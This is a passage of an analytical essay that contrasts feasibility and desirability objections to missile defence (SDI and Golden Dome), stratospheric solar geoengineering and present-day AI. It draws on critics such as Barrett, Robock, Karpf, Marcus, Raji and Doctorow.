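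The defenders' technology improved too, and the cost of reaching orbit fell enormously. SDI's planners had hoped to cut it from about $25,000 a kilogram to less than $1,000, with a rocket that nobody built. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy can now reach orbit for about $1,400 a kilogram. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the price of a defence like the one Trump ordered, and assumes a launch cost of only $500 a kilogram. A critic who had objected only to the price of launches would have to concede.

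Launches would account for less than 5 per cent of the cost of the orbiting interceptors, however, so making launches cheaper still would hardly reduce it. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the budget office expects each satellite to cost $22 million and to last five years before air resistance brings it down. The United States would need roughly 30,000 satellites over 20 years to keep 7,800 in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles at once. The total cost would be $743 billion.

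The physicists estimated that the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to counter an extra missile as North Korea would spend to add it. They used hardware and launch prices from 2012, and commercial methods might cut the cost of the interceptors by a factor of ten or more. Even at a cost ratio of a hundred to one, the defence would fail Nitze's cost test by a wide margin.

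### Golden Dome's price and its first targets

The budget office estimates that the whole system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects that estimate and says the programme will stay within $185 billion. The two figures may not be comparable. The Pentagon has not published its design, so the budget office priced one that fitted Trump's order, and the official figure may cover fewer years or leave out costs that fall under other military budgets. The office said its version could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, and the cheaper system is unlikely to do better unless the Pentagon has found a very different way to build it.

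At a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, Senator Angus King said that nationwide coverage seemed "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the budget office had received its first briefing from the Golden Dome office only five days earlier. Congress provided $24.4 billion in 2025. The Space Force aims to demonstrate an interceptor in orbit by 2028, so the evidence that the most expensive part of the system will work still comes largely from calculation.

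Golden Dome's goal is already narrowing, at least for now. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) reports that the programme's leaders say they will first defend against a strike on the country's leadership or an attack by a state such as North Korea. Other experts have proposed defending only against limited attacks, but even these can be large. A rogue Russian submarine crew could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, more than twice the number of ground-based interceptors the United States has. A single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads.

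### What the critics did

President Bill Clinton's administration responded to test results much as a feasibility objector should. By 2000 it had become more convinced that the country needed a defence against small attacks, but two of the first three interception tests failed, and it left the decision on deployment to the next president. George W. Bush's administration showed that supporters can be as indifferent to test results as opponents. Bush decided to deploy in 2002 although the results were still mixed. His officials exempted the system from the usual rule that the Pentagon tests a weapon before buying it, and most of the interceptors were in place before any of that design had hit a target.

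Some of the strongest feasibility objections came from people who wanted a shield. Spinardi describes a long dispute between Army engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, who preferred ground-based interceptors, and the "Star Warriors", who preferred space-based ones. One of the engineers said that SDI's space weapons "defied the laws of physics, logic and affordability". The Star Warriors replied in a 2007 report that the ground-based system would be effective against only a few missiles with simple decoys. The American Physical Society's group reached a similar conclusion, so hostility to missile defence alone can't explain the low estimate.

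McNamara kept both of his objections for twenty years. In 1967 he thought that a large defence against the Soviet Union would be both futile and counterproductive. According to The New York Review of Books, his book *Blundering Into Disaster* divided SDI into two versions. "Star Wars I" was Reagan's perfect shield, which he thought would remain a dream. "Star Wars II" was a leaky defence that the United States might well build, and he expected it to provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, disagreed about the leaky defence. He accepted that a perfect defence was almost certainly unattainable, but thought a partial one would deter an attacker by adding to its doubts. Better interceptors could not have settled that argument, because both men already assumed that a partial defence was possible.

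Following the government's goals, the American Physical Society has mostly moved on to studying defences against easier targets. In 1987 it assessed beam weapons for use against the Soviet arsenal. By 2003 it was considering whether interceptors could catch a single missile in its boost phase, and it found that none of the schemes it examined would be viable for the foreseeable future. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) notes that the group was careful to make no policy recommendations. But the society's 2025 study says that the drawbacks of the midcourse programme increasingly outweigh its potential benefits, partly because of how Russia and China may respond. The society now objects on grounds of desirability and still doubts feasibility.

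Russia has announced a large new missile, gliding warheads, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, all intended to defeat or avoid American defences. China appears to be building hundreds of new silos. According to the study, American interceptors give China a reason to enlarge its arsenal, because they may soon greatly outnumber the Chinese missiles that would survive an American first strike. Critics in the 1960s and 1980s predicted that missile defences would cause such build-ups. The evidence that they did is good for Russia, whose president has said what the weapons are for, and weaker for China, which might want more silos simply because American offensive missiles have become more accurate. If the physicists are right about the interceptors, any build-up they cause is also harm done by a defence that doesn't work.

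Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-led the study, makes both objections outright. In *Congress Should Rein in Foolhardy Pursuit of Golden Dome Program* (Grego, 2026), she calls Golden Dome technically unrealistic and "profoundly destabilizing". Her organisation was already publishing criticism of SDI's feasibility in 1984. It has kept its objections each time the goal of missile defence changed, though the technical one is now more specific. By October 2026 she and Lamb were concentrating on the smaller attacks that Golden Dome's managers had chosen to defend against first.

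The physicist Richard Garwin went further towards accepting a defence. In 2000 he co-wrote a study of how decoys could defeat the planned American system. In 2017 and 2018 he proposed drones that would circle near North Korea and shoot down its missiles as they rose, before they could release decoys. The United States could place these drones where they did not threaten Russian or Chinese missiles, which would remove much of the reason for an arms race. His objections had narrowed to designs that decoys could fool or that would alarm the larger powers. North Korea then tested the Hwasong-18 missile. Lamb and colleagues calculate that if North Korea chose its launch sites well, even interceptors faster than some of those Garwin proposed would be too slow to protect the United States from this missile.

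## Solar geoengineering: objections to a technology that may be easy

Many physicists agreed with critics of missile defence that a shield would not work. Critics of solar geoengineering cannot easily make the same objection, because volcanic eruptions have already cooled the Earth by putting particles high in the atmosphere. Many of these critics fear instead that the technology is too easy.

The leading proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, up to about 20 kilometres above the ground, where it would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Similar droplets from coal smoke fall out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but droplets in the stratosphere can last for a year or more, long enough for winds to spread them around the world. Aircraft would have to keep releasing the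 gas to replace the droplets that fell.

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines is the best evidence that solar geoengineering would work. *Safeguarding the polar regions from dangerous geoengineering* (Siegert et al., 2025) opposes the idea, but reports that the eruption put about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and lowered the average global temperature by roughly 0.5°C for nearly two years.

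However, Pinatubo was a single burst, whereas a cooling programme might last for decades. With continuous spraying, some of the new material would stick to existing droplets, making them larger. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Roberts (2026) and Dakota Gruener of the research organisation Reflective discuss gaps in the science, including a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics.

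Whether the technology works also depends on the stated goal. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) summarises a long series of comparisons between climate models, in which reflecting sunlight reduced warming but could not control temperature and rainfall at the same time. If carbon dioxide kept rising and the particles held the temperature steady, average rainfall would fall. A critic can therefore accept that the particles would cool the planet and still doubt that they would restore the old climate. Scientists have a better chance of resolving such doubts than the builders of a missile shield had, because no adversary is designing decoys to defeat the particles.

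### Cheap enough for one country to try

Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, argued that low cost makes geoengineering both attractive and dangerous. Cutting emissions enough to stop global warming requires many countries to pay for something that benefits everyone, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. But one country could carry out geoengineering alone, and would gain by doing so if its own yearly benefit exceeded the yearly cost. Barrett therefore expected that some country would try.

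Barrett gives enough figures to check this condition for the United States. One estimate put the country's losses from climate change at about $2.5 billion a year, and two others put the cost of offsetting global warming at $1 billion and $8 billion a year. If geoengineering prevented all these losses, the United States would gain $1.5 billion a year at the lower cost but lose $5.5 billion at the higher one. At $8 billion, it would need partners. Four countries with benefits of $2.5 billion each could share the cost and come out ahead, but if three refused to pay, the fourth would have no reason to start. On these figures, the case for a country acting alone depended on the lower cost estimate, which one expert Barrett cites thought was too low.

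*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) simplifies the problem by treating the cost of solar geoengineering as zero. A free driver gives everyone more of something than most of them want, whereas a free rider lets other people pay for something everyone wants.

Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5°C of cooling. Any country can add particles, but nobody can easily remove them. The country that wants 1.5°C sprays until it gets that much cooling, and the other four get the same amount. Weitzman proposed counting too much cooling as three times as bad as too little, so in the table a country loses three points for each degree of cooling beyond what it wants and one point for each degree short of it.

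| Who decides | Cooling | Total loss for the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sprays | 0°C | 3.0 |
| Vote requiring a three-quarters majority | 0.3°C | 2.7 |
| The country that wants the most | 1.5°C | 13.5 |

Four of the five countries prefer 0.3°C of cooling to none, enough for a three-quarters majority. Only three would vote for more, so the cooling stops at 0.3°C. Weitzman proved that in his model this voting rule always produces the level with the lowest total loss. He called the proposal naive, because countries rarely let an international vote bind them.

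The objection in the last row of the table is to the technology doing exactly what its operator intended, and it becomes stronger as the equipment gets cheaper.

The model leaves out what the other four countries might do to stop the fifth. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a programme to cool the world by 1°C by mid-century, which would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft. They thought only ten states could provide these, and only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. Wake Smith estimated in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that even a smaller programme to cool the polar regions would need about $35 billion for aircraft and airports.

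More than half of the researchers in a *New Scientist* poll, described by HeraldNet, expected a "rogue actor" such as a company, a billionaire or a single state to drive deployment. If Horton and his colleagues are right, many of those researchers are too worried about small players. Evidence that a technology is harder than people thought usually counts against it, but here it also weakens one of the main objections, that a rogue actor could deploy it.

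### Sorting Robock's reasons, and Hulme's

The climate scientist Alan Robock listed *20 reasons why geoengineering may be a bad idea* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008). The reasons fall into three groups, though a few could fit more than one.

| Type of objection | Robock's reasons |
|---|---|
| Feasibility (4) | Human error; cost; consequences that models can't predict; continued ocean acidification |
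| Side effects (9) | Changes in regional climate; ozone loss; effects on plants; acid rain; effects on high clouds; whiter skies; less sunlight for solar power; damage from the delivery system; no way to remove the particles quickly |
| Desirability (7) | Rapid warming if spraying stops; weaker efforts to cut emissions; commercial control; military use; conflict with treaties; disagreement over the best temperature; doubtful moral authority |

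Side effects are, strictly speaking, a desirability objection, because they are harms from a system that works. But it helps to treat them separately because engineers can try to reduce them. Calcium carbonate particles, for example, might damage the ozone layer less than sulphates, but no choice of particle would settle a disagreement between Russia and India about how warm the world should be.

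The oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide and becoming more acidic, however well the particles cooled the air. This is a feasibility objection only if the goal is to solve the whole problem of carbon dioxide. If the goal is only to lower the temperature, acidification limits what success would achieve.

In an ethical assessment printed with Robock's article, a colleague of his imagined geoengineering that cooled the Earth without side effects and benefited everyone equally. He thought complaints about who controlled it would then carry little weight. This seems right for a one-off choice, but less so for a system that has to run for generations, because a government that used it fairly might lose power to one that did not.

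Robock later dropped his doubts about the price. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Smoke and mirrors are not the solution to global warming* reports that putting sulphur gases into the stratosphere would be "comparatively inexpensive", and mentions at least 27 reasons why it might be a bad idea. He could reasonably stay opposed, because most of his original reasons did not depend on cost.

The geographer Mike Hulme argued in his 2014 book *Can Science Fix Climate Change?* that injecting particles into the stratosphere was undesirable, ungovernable and unreliable. The first is a desirability objection. Unreliability combines doubts about whether anyone could produce the intended climate with worries about side effects. Whether ungovernability is a feasibility objection depends on the goal. One powerful country might manage to cool the planet without anyone else's consent, but a project that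 required every country's agreement could fail to get it.

The 2022 call for an international non-use agreement relies even less on the claim that the technology would fail. Its supporters argued that nobody could ever fully know the risks, that hopes for the technology would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that existing institutions could not control it fairly. The first reason concerns side effects and the other two concern desirability. All three could hold even if particles would cool the Earth. The proposed agreement would rule out deployment, outdoor experiments, patents, public funding and support from international institutions.

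### Weaker emission cuts and sudden warming

Two of the most common objections depend on geoengineering working, or at least on people expecting it to.

Critics fear that governments will make less effort to cut emissions if they think they can cool the planet later. A later version of Robock's list, on a Rutgers University slide, attributes this to "the prospect of it working". The expectation alone is enough to cause this harm, even if nobody ever uses the technology. The damage would be greatest if governments relied on the technology and it then failed, leaving higher emissions and no cooling.

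The experimental evidence for this fear is mixed. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay for cuts in carbon emissions. Those who had learned about stratospheric particles paid for more cuts than those who had not, perhaps because the idea made climate change seem more serious. But Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that Americans worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions when geoengineering was described to them as a major solution.

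Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups play a game in which "citizens" paid to prevent a climate disaster and a "policymaker" could also use geoengineering. The citizens kept paying when geoengineering was available. The policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided geoengineering even when it would have left everyone better off.

These experiments test ordinary people with small sums at stake, whereas critics often worry more about governments and oil companies. Siegert and colleagues warn of "predatory delay", in which powerful institutions promote a future technology to protect their profits now. They cite research showing that cafeteria customers do less to avoid wasting food if they know their leftovers will become compost. That supports the general idea that expecting a remedy can weaken prevention, but oil companies have much stronger financial motives than cafeteria customers,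 so the compost study and the geoengineering experiments provide only limited evidence about how those companies would behave.

The other objection is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if spraying stopped suddenly. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the world by 2.5°C and particles hold the warming to 1.5°C. If the spraying stops for good, most of the 1°C that the particles had offset could appear within a decade or two. That is several times faster than recent warming and would leave farmers and wildlife much less time to adapt. If governments had also used the cooling as an excuse to emit more, the offset warming might be 2°C and the shock about twice as large.

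Parker and Irvine replied in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that countries could probably prevent such a shock. The droplets take months to fall, so a short interruption would cause little warming. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and resume spraying if one of them stopped. Governments that wanted to end the programme could reduce the spraying gradually. Barrett had argued that a country with good reason to start would have at least as good a reason to continue.

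This reply partly conflicts with the fear of a free driver. Cheap, widely available equipment makes it easier for one country to start without permission, but it also makes it less likely that everyone will stop at once. A critic can still worry about both dangers, but conditions that make one very likely tend to make the other less likely.

Parker and Irvine's reply is most convincing over a few decades in which powerful countries remain stable. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) reports that four climate scientists said spraying would have to continue for a century or more, and the reply is less reassuring over that period. At Barrett's higher estimate of $8 billion a year, a century of spraying would cost $800 billion. The article calls geoengineering frightfully expensive, but this is less than the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for 20 years of Golden Dome. The cost would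 rise if emissions continued, because the aircraft would have to carry more material each year.

### From Crutzen's essay to the disputes of 2026

In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay that made geoengineering a more respectable subject. He was reluctant to write it, but he despaired of countries cutting emissions quickly enough. Some scientists opposed publishing it. According to Barrett, they feared that acknowledging that the technology was feasible would weaken people's resolve to deal with greenhouse gases.

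Outdoor experiments were even more controversial. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of material from a balloon and study how the particles behaved. Its Swedish host withdrew in 2021 after Indigenous people in the Arctic, other campaigners and several Swedish universities objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything. Two kilograms could not have changed the climate, so much of the opposition must have been about where the research might lead.

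In 2025 several researchers argued that solar geoengineering was harder than its reputation suggested. Hack and colleagues, at Columbia University, studied mineral particles that might replace sulphates. They warned that some minerals could be in short supply and that the particles might clump together and so reflect less sunlight. The study is a reason to doubt some of the proposed improvements on sulphates, but it does not weaken the evidence from Pinatubo.

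Siegert and his colleagues went much further. They examined five ideas for protecting the polar regions, including stratospheric particles and giant seabed curtains to keep warm water away from ice sheets. They concluded that all five were "not feasible" and would be "environmentally dangerous". Like the critics of a missile shield, they can consistently make both objections, as long as they have separate evidence for each.

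They give strong evidence that some of the ideas are infeasible. Covering a tenth of the Arctic Ocean with machines to thicken its ice, for example, would take about 10 million pumps. Their case against stratospheric particles is weaker. They say that the particles do nothing in the dark polar winter and fall out sooner at high latitudes, but they also report that a polar programme could in theory be operating by 2040 if governments decided to launch one by 2030. The obstacles they list include money, governance and legal responsibility. These are serious, but governments could overcome some of them if they became desperate enough. Other climate scientists disputed the claim about winter and replied that spraying at lower latitudes could also cool the poles.

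More than a hundred scientists signed a reply, SRM360's *Open Letter*, which did not recommend deployment but asked for more research, saying it would help societies tell harmful ideas from effective ones. In September 2026, *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reported a leading scientist's argument that the world should treat the technology as a serious option. The next month, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate interventions in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

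Money for experiments was growing too. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research into cooling the climate. Some of it would fund small outdoor tests, such as thickening sea ice and spraying seawater to brighten clouds. Another test would expose mineral dust to the stratosphere on a balloon without releasing it. Private investors backed Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that raised $60 million and, according to Prospect, planned "controlled outdoor experiments". Atmos' *With Geoengineering, a Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* reports that the company published details of its particles in May 2026 and has applied to patent them.

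Governments also began to prohibit the technology. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after the American company Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there without permission. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025, and legislators in many other states introduced bills. Some supporters of the American bans believed, wrongly, that aircraft were already spraying chemicals on the public, so not all these laws reflect a judgement that geoengineering works.

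### Does opposing research keep the question open?

Someone who thinks geoengineering would be harmful if it worked has a reason not to want anyone to find out that it works. The majority of the General Advisory Committee took a similar view of the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But a critic who has helped prevent experiments should be careful about citing the lack of results as evidence that the technology can't work.

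Hulme's *The False Promises of Polar Geoengineering (Research)* (2025) avoids this problem by arguing that more research can't resolve the cultural, ethical and political difficulties, which would remain even if the engineering were perfect. Siegert and his colleagues are in a harder position, because they oppose further research partly on the grounds of infeasibility while listing many uncertainties that research might reduce. They can reply that limited research money is better spent on cutting emissions. That is a fair argument about priorities, but it requires confidence that the ideas are poor.

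One of the critics' own examples shows how useful research can be. The Arctic Ice Project hoped to protect sea ice by scattering tiny reflective glass beads on it. Other researchers calculated that this would take about 360 million tonnes of beads a year and that the beads would warm the ice. The project closed after tests found possible risks to the Arctic food web. This research supported the critics' objections, and without it the idea might still have looked promising.

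Research can also fail to settle a question. Between 1993 and 2011, scientists added iron to the ocean in 19 experiments to see whether the resulting growth of plankton would carry carbon into the deep sea. The results were inconclusive, partly because the scientists watched for only a few weeks afterward.

Blocking public research does not stop everyone. MIT Technology Review says that most researchers had held back from releasing particles in the stratosphere largely because earlier proposals met fierce opposition. Luke Iseman, who later co-founded Make Sunsets, launched balloons without asking permission. His flights show that opposition can leave experiments to less careful people. But each "cooling credit" his company sold covered only about a gram of sulphur dioxide, far too little to reveal anything about the climate.

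Larger scientific tests have a similar limit. RealClimate (2009), a website run by climate scientists, pointed to two recent eruptions that had released 1.5 million and 1 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Observers could see the clouds in the stratosphere, but injections that small would change the climate too little to tell the effect apart from ordinary weather. Small experiments can show how particles form, clump and react with ozone, and opposing them does leave those questions unanswered. Measuring the effect on rainfall would take an injection closer in size to Pinatubo's, or many years of smaller ones. As with the software for Reagan's shield, nobody could fully test the system before deciding whether to use it.

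## Critics of today's AI: useless, dangerous, or both

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, whereas missile shields and solar geoengineering have mostly existed as plans or small tests. AI's critics can therefore argue from what it does as well as from what it might do. But critics were making both objections long before today's systems existed.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a feasibility objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers in the 1960s mostly wrote programs that followed explicit rules, and he argued that people don't think that way. Someone who walks into a kitchen knows at once which few of its thousand details matter, thanks to a body, habits and years of living among other people, and nobody could write all of that down as rules. Today's models learn from examples, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly, but Dreyfus later argued that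 a learning machine would also fall short unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried more about what people would let computers do. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, as the linguist Emily Bender recounts in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but wrote that "they ought not be given such tasks."

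In the passage that Bender quotes, Weizenbaum objected that nobody yet had any way to make computers wise. This is partly a feasibility objection, because if the goal is a wise verdict and not just any verdict, the computers of 1976 could not achieve it. A wise computer would remove the objection. Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum went further and argued that people should keep some kinds of thinking for themselves however intelligent machines became, an objection that better computers could not answer.

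### Palantir and ShotSpotter

David Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, separated the two kinds of criticism in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* (2023). Sometimes a technology works as intended and causes trouble because so many people have it. Apple's AirTags help people find their keys, but a stalker can drop one into a woman's bag and follow her. At other times a technology doesn't work as advertised, yet organisations build it into important systems. American states did this when they automated welfare services with bad data, in ways the public could not inspect. Karpf thought prominent warnings about AI neglected the harm done by technology that doesn't work.

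One of Karpf's students wanted to write a paper about Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies and police forces. The student thought Palantir was evil because it helped drones find targets and police harass black people. He also thought its models worked badly. Karpf spent the semester asking him which it was, and compared him to a diner who complains that the food is inedible and the portions are too small.

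The student wasn't necessarily contradicting himself, since software can identify some targets correctly and others wrongly. But his complaints need different remedies. If the software picks the wrong people, the government can order independent audits and require it, as Karpf suggests, to make fewer errors than the system it replaces. If the drone strikes themselves are wrong, better software won't help and might make governments more willing to order them.

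Karpf's later essay, *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (2024), uses the example of ShotSpotter, which places microphones around a city to help the police locate gunfire. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported worries about privacy after the sensors in one city recorded an argument in the street. In 2024 it reported on an audit that found the system wasted police officers' time. Both criticisms can be true, because the privacy worry requires only that the microphones work, while the auditors were judging whether the alerts were useful. Karpf adds that the system didn't improve, although governments had bought it believing that it inevitably would.

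### Newton's two camps

Karpf was replying to the journalist Casey Newton, whose article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, 5 December 2024) sorted AI's critics into two camps. Newton wrote that critics outside the industry tended to think AI "is fake and sucks", while people who built or studied it tended to think it was "real and dangerous". He agreed with the second camp.

Newton pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the next year. This shows that people wanted AI, but not that it worked, since investors also believed in Theranos, the blood-testing company whose machines didn't work. His stronger evidence was that GPT-4 correctly answered the questions that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, had used to expose earlier models' mistakes. As evidence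 of danger, Newton cited Amazon's security chief, who had seen attempted cyberattacks rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months.

Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had offered a false choice, because a stupid AI can be dangerous. He said that one could consistently doubt both that larger language models would lead to human-level AI and that the companies would make money, and still think the existing tools dangerous because they are powerful and unreliable. Karpf likewise wrote that sceptics thought AI very dangerous "specifically because it does not work as-advertised". He gave the example of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. The technology did not arrive on time, so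 if hospitals had listened, patients would have suffered from a shortage of radiologists.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, objected that Newton had misdescribed the sceptics. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts them into eight groups, one of which is Marcus alone. For each group, Riley asks whether it thinks AI is fake or sucks. He answers "no" for seven groups and "kind of" for the eighth, commentators who expect AI to fade like other technology fads. His answer for teachers is a good one: if AI were fake, they would not have to worry about students using it to avoid thinking.

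Newton's critics were right that his labels tie a judgement about what AI can do to a judgement about whether it does harm, when people can combine those judgements in any way. But Marcus's examples don't all support the claim that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable. He mentions a system that invents facts and helps to aim weapons, whose failures would kill people. He also mentions using an AI that is blind to facts to produce propaganda. A propagandist doesn't need the facts to be right, so the objection here is to an AI that does what its user wants.

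Newton was right to say that nobody should take comfort from AI's present failings. Marcus largely agreed, writing that even a 5 per cent chance that he was wrong about the limits of language models would be reason enough to prepare. He also denied that sceptics were comforting anyone. Newton judged the direction of the technology better than Marcus, who said he would "bet a lot" that the returns from language models were diminishing or soon would be. Models have since gone far beyond those of 2024. Harm from unreliable AI is still a serious objection, but critics have to check whether it still applies to each new model.

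### Systems that fail the people they judge

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, made the fullest case that broken AI does harm. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. In Michigan, for example, software called MIDAS falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. One went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him.

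In another case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for foreign students who had sent someone else to take their English exams in Britain. It classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 per cent. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong.

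The collection is evidence of how AI fails and of which failures will outlast today's models. It can't show how often AI fails, because the researchers chose cases in which it did. Better engineering could prevent mistakes like Idaho's, where the state set limits on disability assistance using a formula built from records so poor that it had to throw out two-thirds of them. But no model can infer criminality from a face, because the two aren't connected, or predict crime properly from police records that omit much of it. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals also felt they had no authority to question the system's results. More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but it would not give officials the authority to correct those that remained.

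Raji and colleagues complain that people who debate AI's dangers usually assume that it works. They borrow the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's sales claims to make its product sound frightening. Critics who object only to what an AI product would do if it worked may help to sell it. *Dissent* saw the opposite mistake in opponents of missile defence, who asked only for proof that the system worked and so conceded that a working one would be good.

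The researchers apply this to the fear of losing control of highly intelligent machines. If the danger is that AI will work too well, they write, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". The future machine would have to work, but the software on sale in 2022 doesn't have to. Someone could think MIDAS was useless and still worry about a much better system decades later. Both concerns have since appeared in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprinted the researchers' classification of failures and counted products that don't work among the risks of general-purpose AI.

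### A system that can't do your job

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, suggests why employers might buy AI that can't do the work. In a talk quoted by Willison (2025), he says AI companies promise investors that a boss will replace a worker with AI, keep half of the worker's salary and pay the AI company the other half. Whether the boss does so depends on what they believe the AI can do and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

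Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer pays ten people $80,000 each to assess claims. It fires nine of them, saving $720,000, and pays an AI company half of that for software to replace them. The software's mistakes cost customers $1 million, but few complain, so the insurer refunds only $100,000. The system works for the insurer, which is $260,000 better off, but leaves its customers $900,000 worse off.

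The tenth employee now spends all day checking the software's decisions. Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, calls such a person a reverse centaur, because they assist a machine, whereas a centaur is a person assisted by one. Doctorow also uses the idea to explain why some people find a tool worse than useless while others love it, in a passage from his 2026 book quoted in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (Solove, 2026). He thinks the first group had the tool forced on them and the second chose when to use it. This is plausible, but people also choose tools for tasks the tools do well, so their enthusiasm may partly reflect the task.

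Checking can also get worse as the software gets better. Suppose the software makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The employee knows it is bad, so he reads carefully and catches 95 per cent of them, leaving 10. A better version makes only 30 mistakes, but the employee has begun to trust it and catches half, leaving 15. A third version makes 5 mistakes and the employee catches none, leaving 5. Customers are worst off with the second version, so improving the software does not steadily reduce this kind of harm.

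If the software eventually did the job as well as the nine people it replaced, the customers would have no complaint, but the nine would still be out of work. Doctorow's criticism would then be a desirability objection, and he seems prepared for that. *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), an interview in Jacobin, presents whether AI can do your job as an unproductive question. Doctorow says it matters much more "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to". Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, admires the idea of the reverse centaur but thinks Doctorow is wrong about what AI can do. Miessler could be right about that and Doctorow could still be right about reverse centaurs, because a machine that is good at a job can make its human assistant miserable.

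### *The AI Con*

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made both objections in a single paragraph of *The AI Con* (2025). They write that what companies are developing as AI "does not work, nor is it helpful" for an overwhelming share of the world's people, and that "the development of mass automation tools is not socially desirable". The two objections form a dilemma like the one SDI's critics used, so they are consistent, but each needs its own evidence.

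In a hostile review, *“The AI Con” Con*, the blogger benthams quotes that paragraph and accuses Bender and Hanna of inconsistency elsewhere in the book. According to the review, they say that AI is mostly useless but also that it will take people's jobs. The reviewer asks, "If AI produces useless slop, then how is it replacing writers?"

Doctorow's argument is one answer. A publisher can fire its writers because it expects the software to be good, or because readers will put up with something worse. Bender's 2026 article gives a better answer, that a system can partly work. After ChatGPT appeared, translators lost work and were offered jobs correcting machine translations instead, which paid less but took nearly as much effort. The software was good enough to lower the price of a translation, but a translator still had to correct its output.

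The reviewer's question still raises some doubt about the larger claim that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment. If AI were useless to everyone, including employers, companies that replaced their staff with it would lose customers and have to hire people again. Useless software could cause a wave of layoffs, but it is unlikely to destroy jobs permanently across an economy unless customers can't tell the difference or have nowhere else to go. Anyone who predicts lasting mass unemployment therefore has to accept that AI will do a lot of the work tolerably well.

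The table sorts the main claims in the book, as the review reports them, and in Bender's article.

| Claim | What it needs from AI |
|---|---|
| AI will do little for science | Failure |
| Chatbots fool people into seeing a mind behind the text | Fluent writing, but no understanding |
| Employers replace good jobs with worse, cheaper ones | Partial success, or an employer who expects it |
| Mass automation is undesirable | Success |
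| Facial recognition threatens people | Either: it may track the right person or accuse the wrong one |
| Officials use software to avoid responsibility | Neither, as long as people accept its decisions |
| Data centres use too much energy and water | Neither, as long as companies build and run them |

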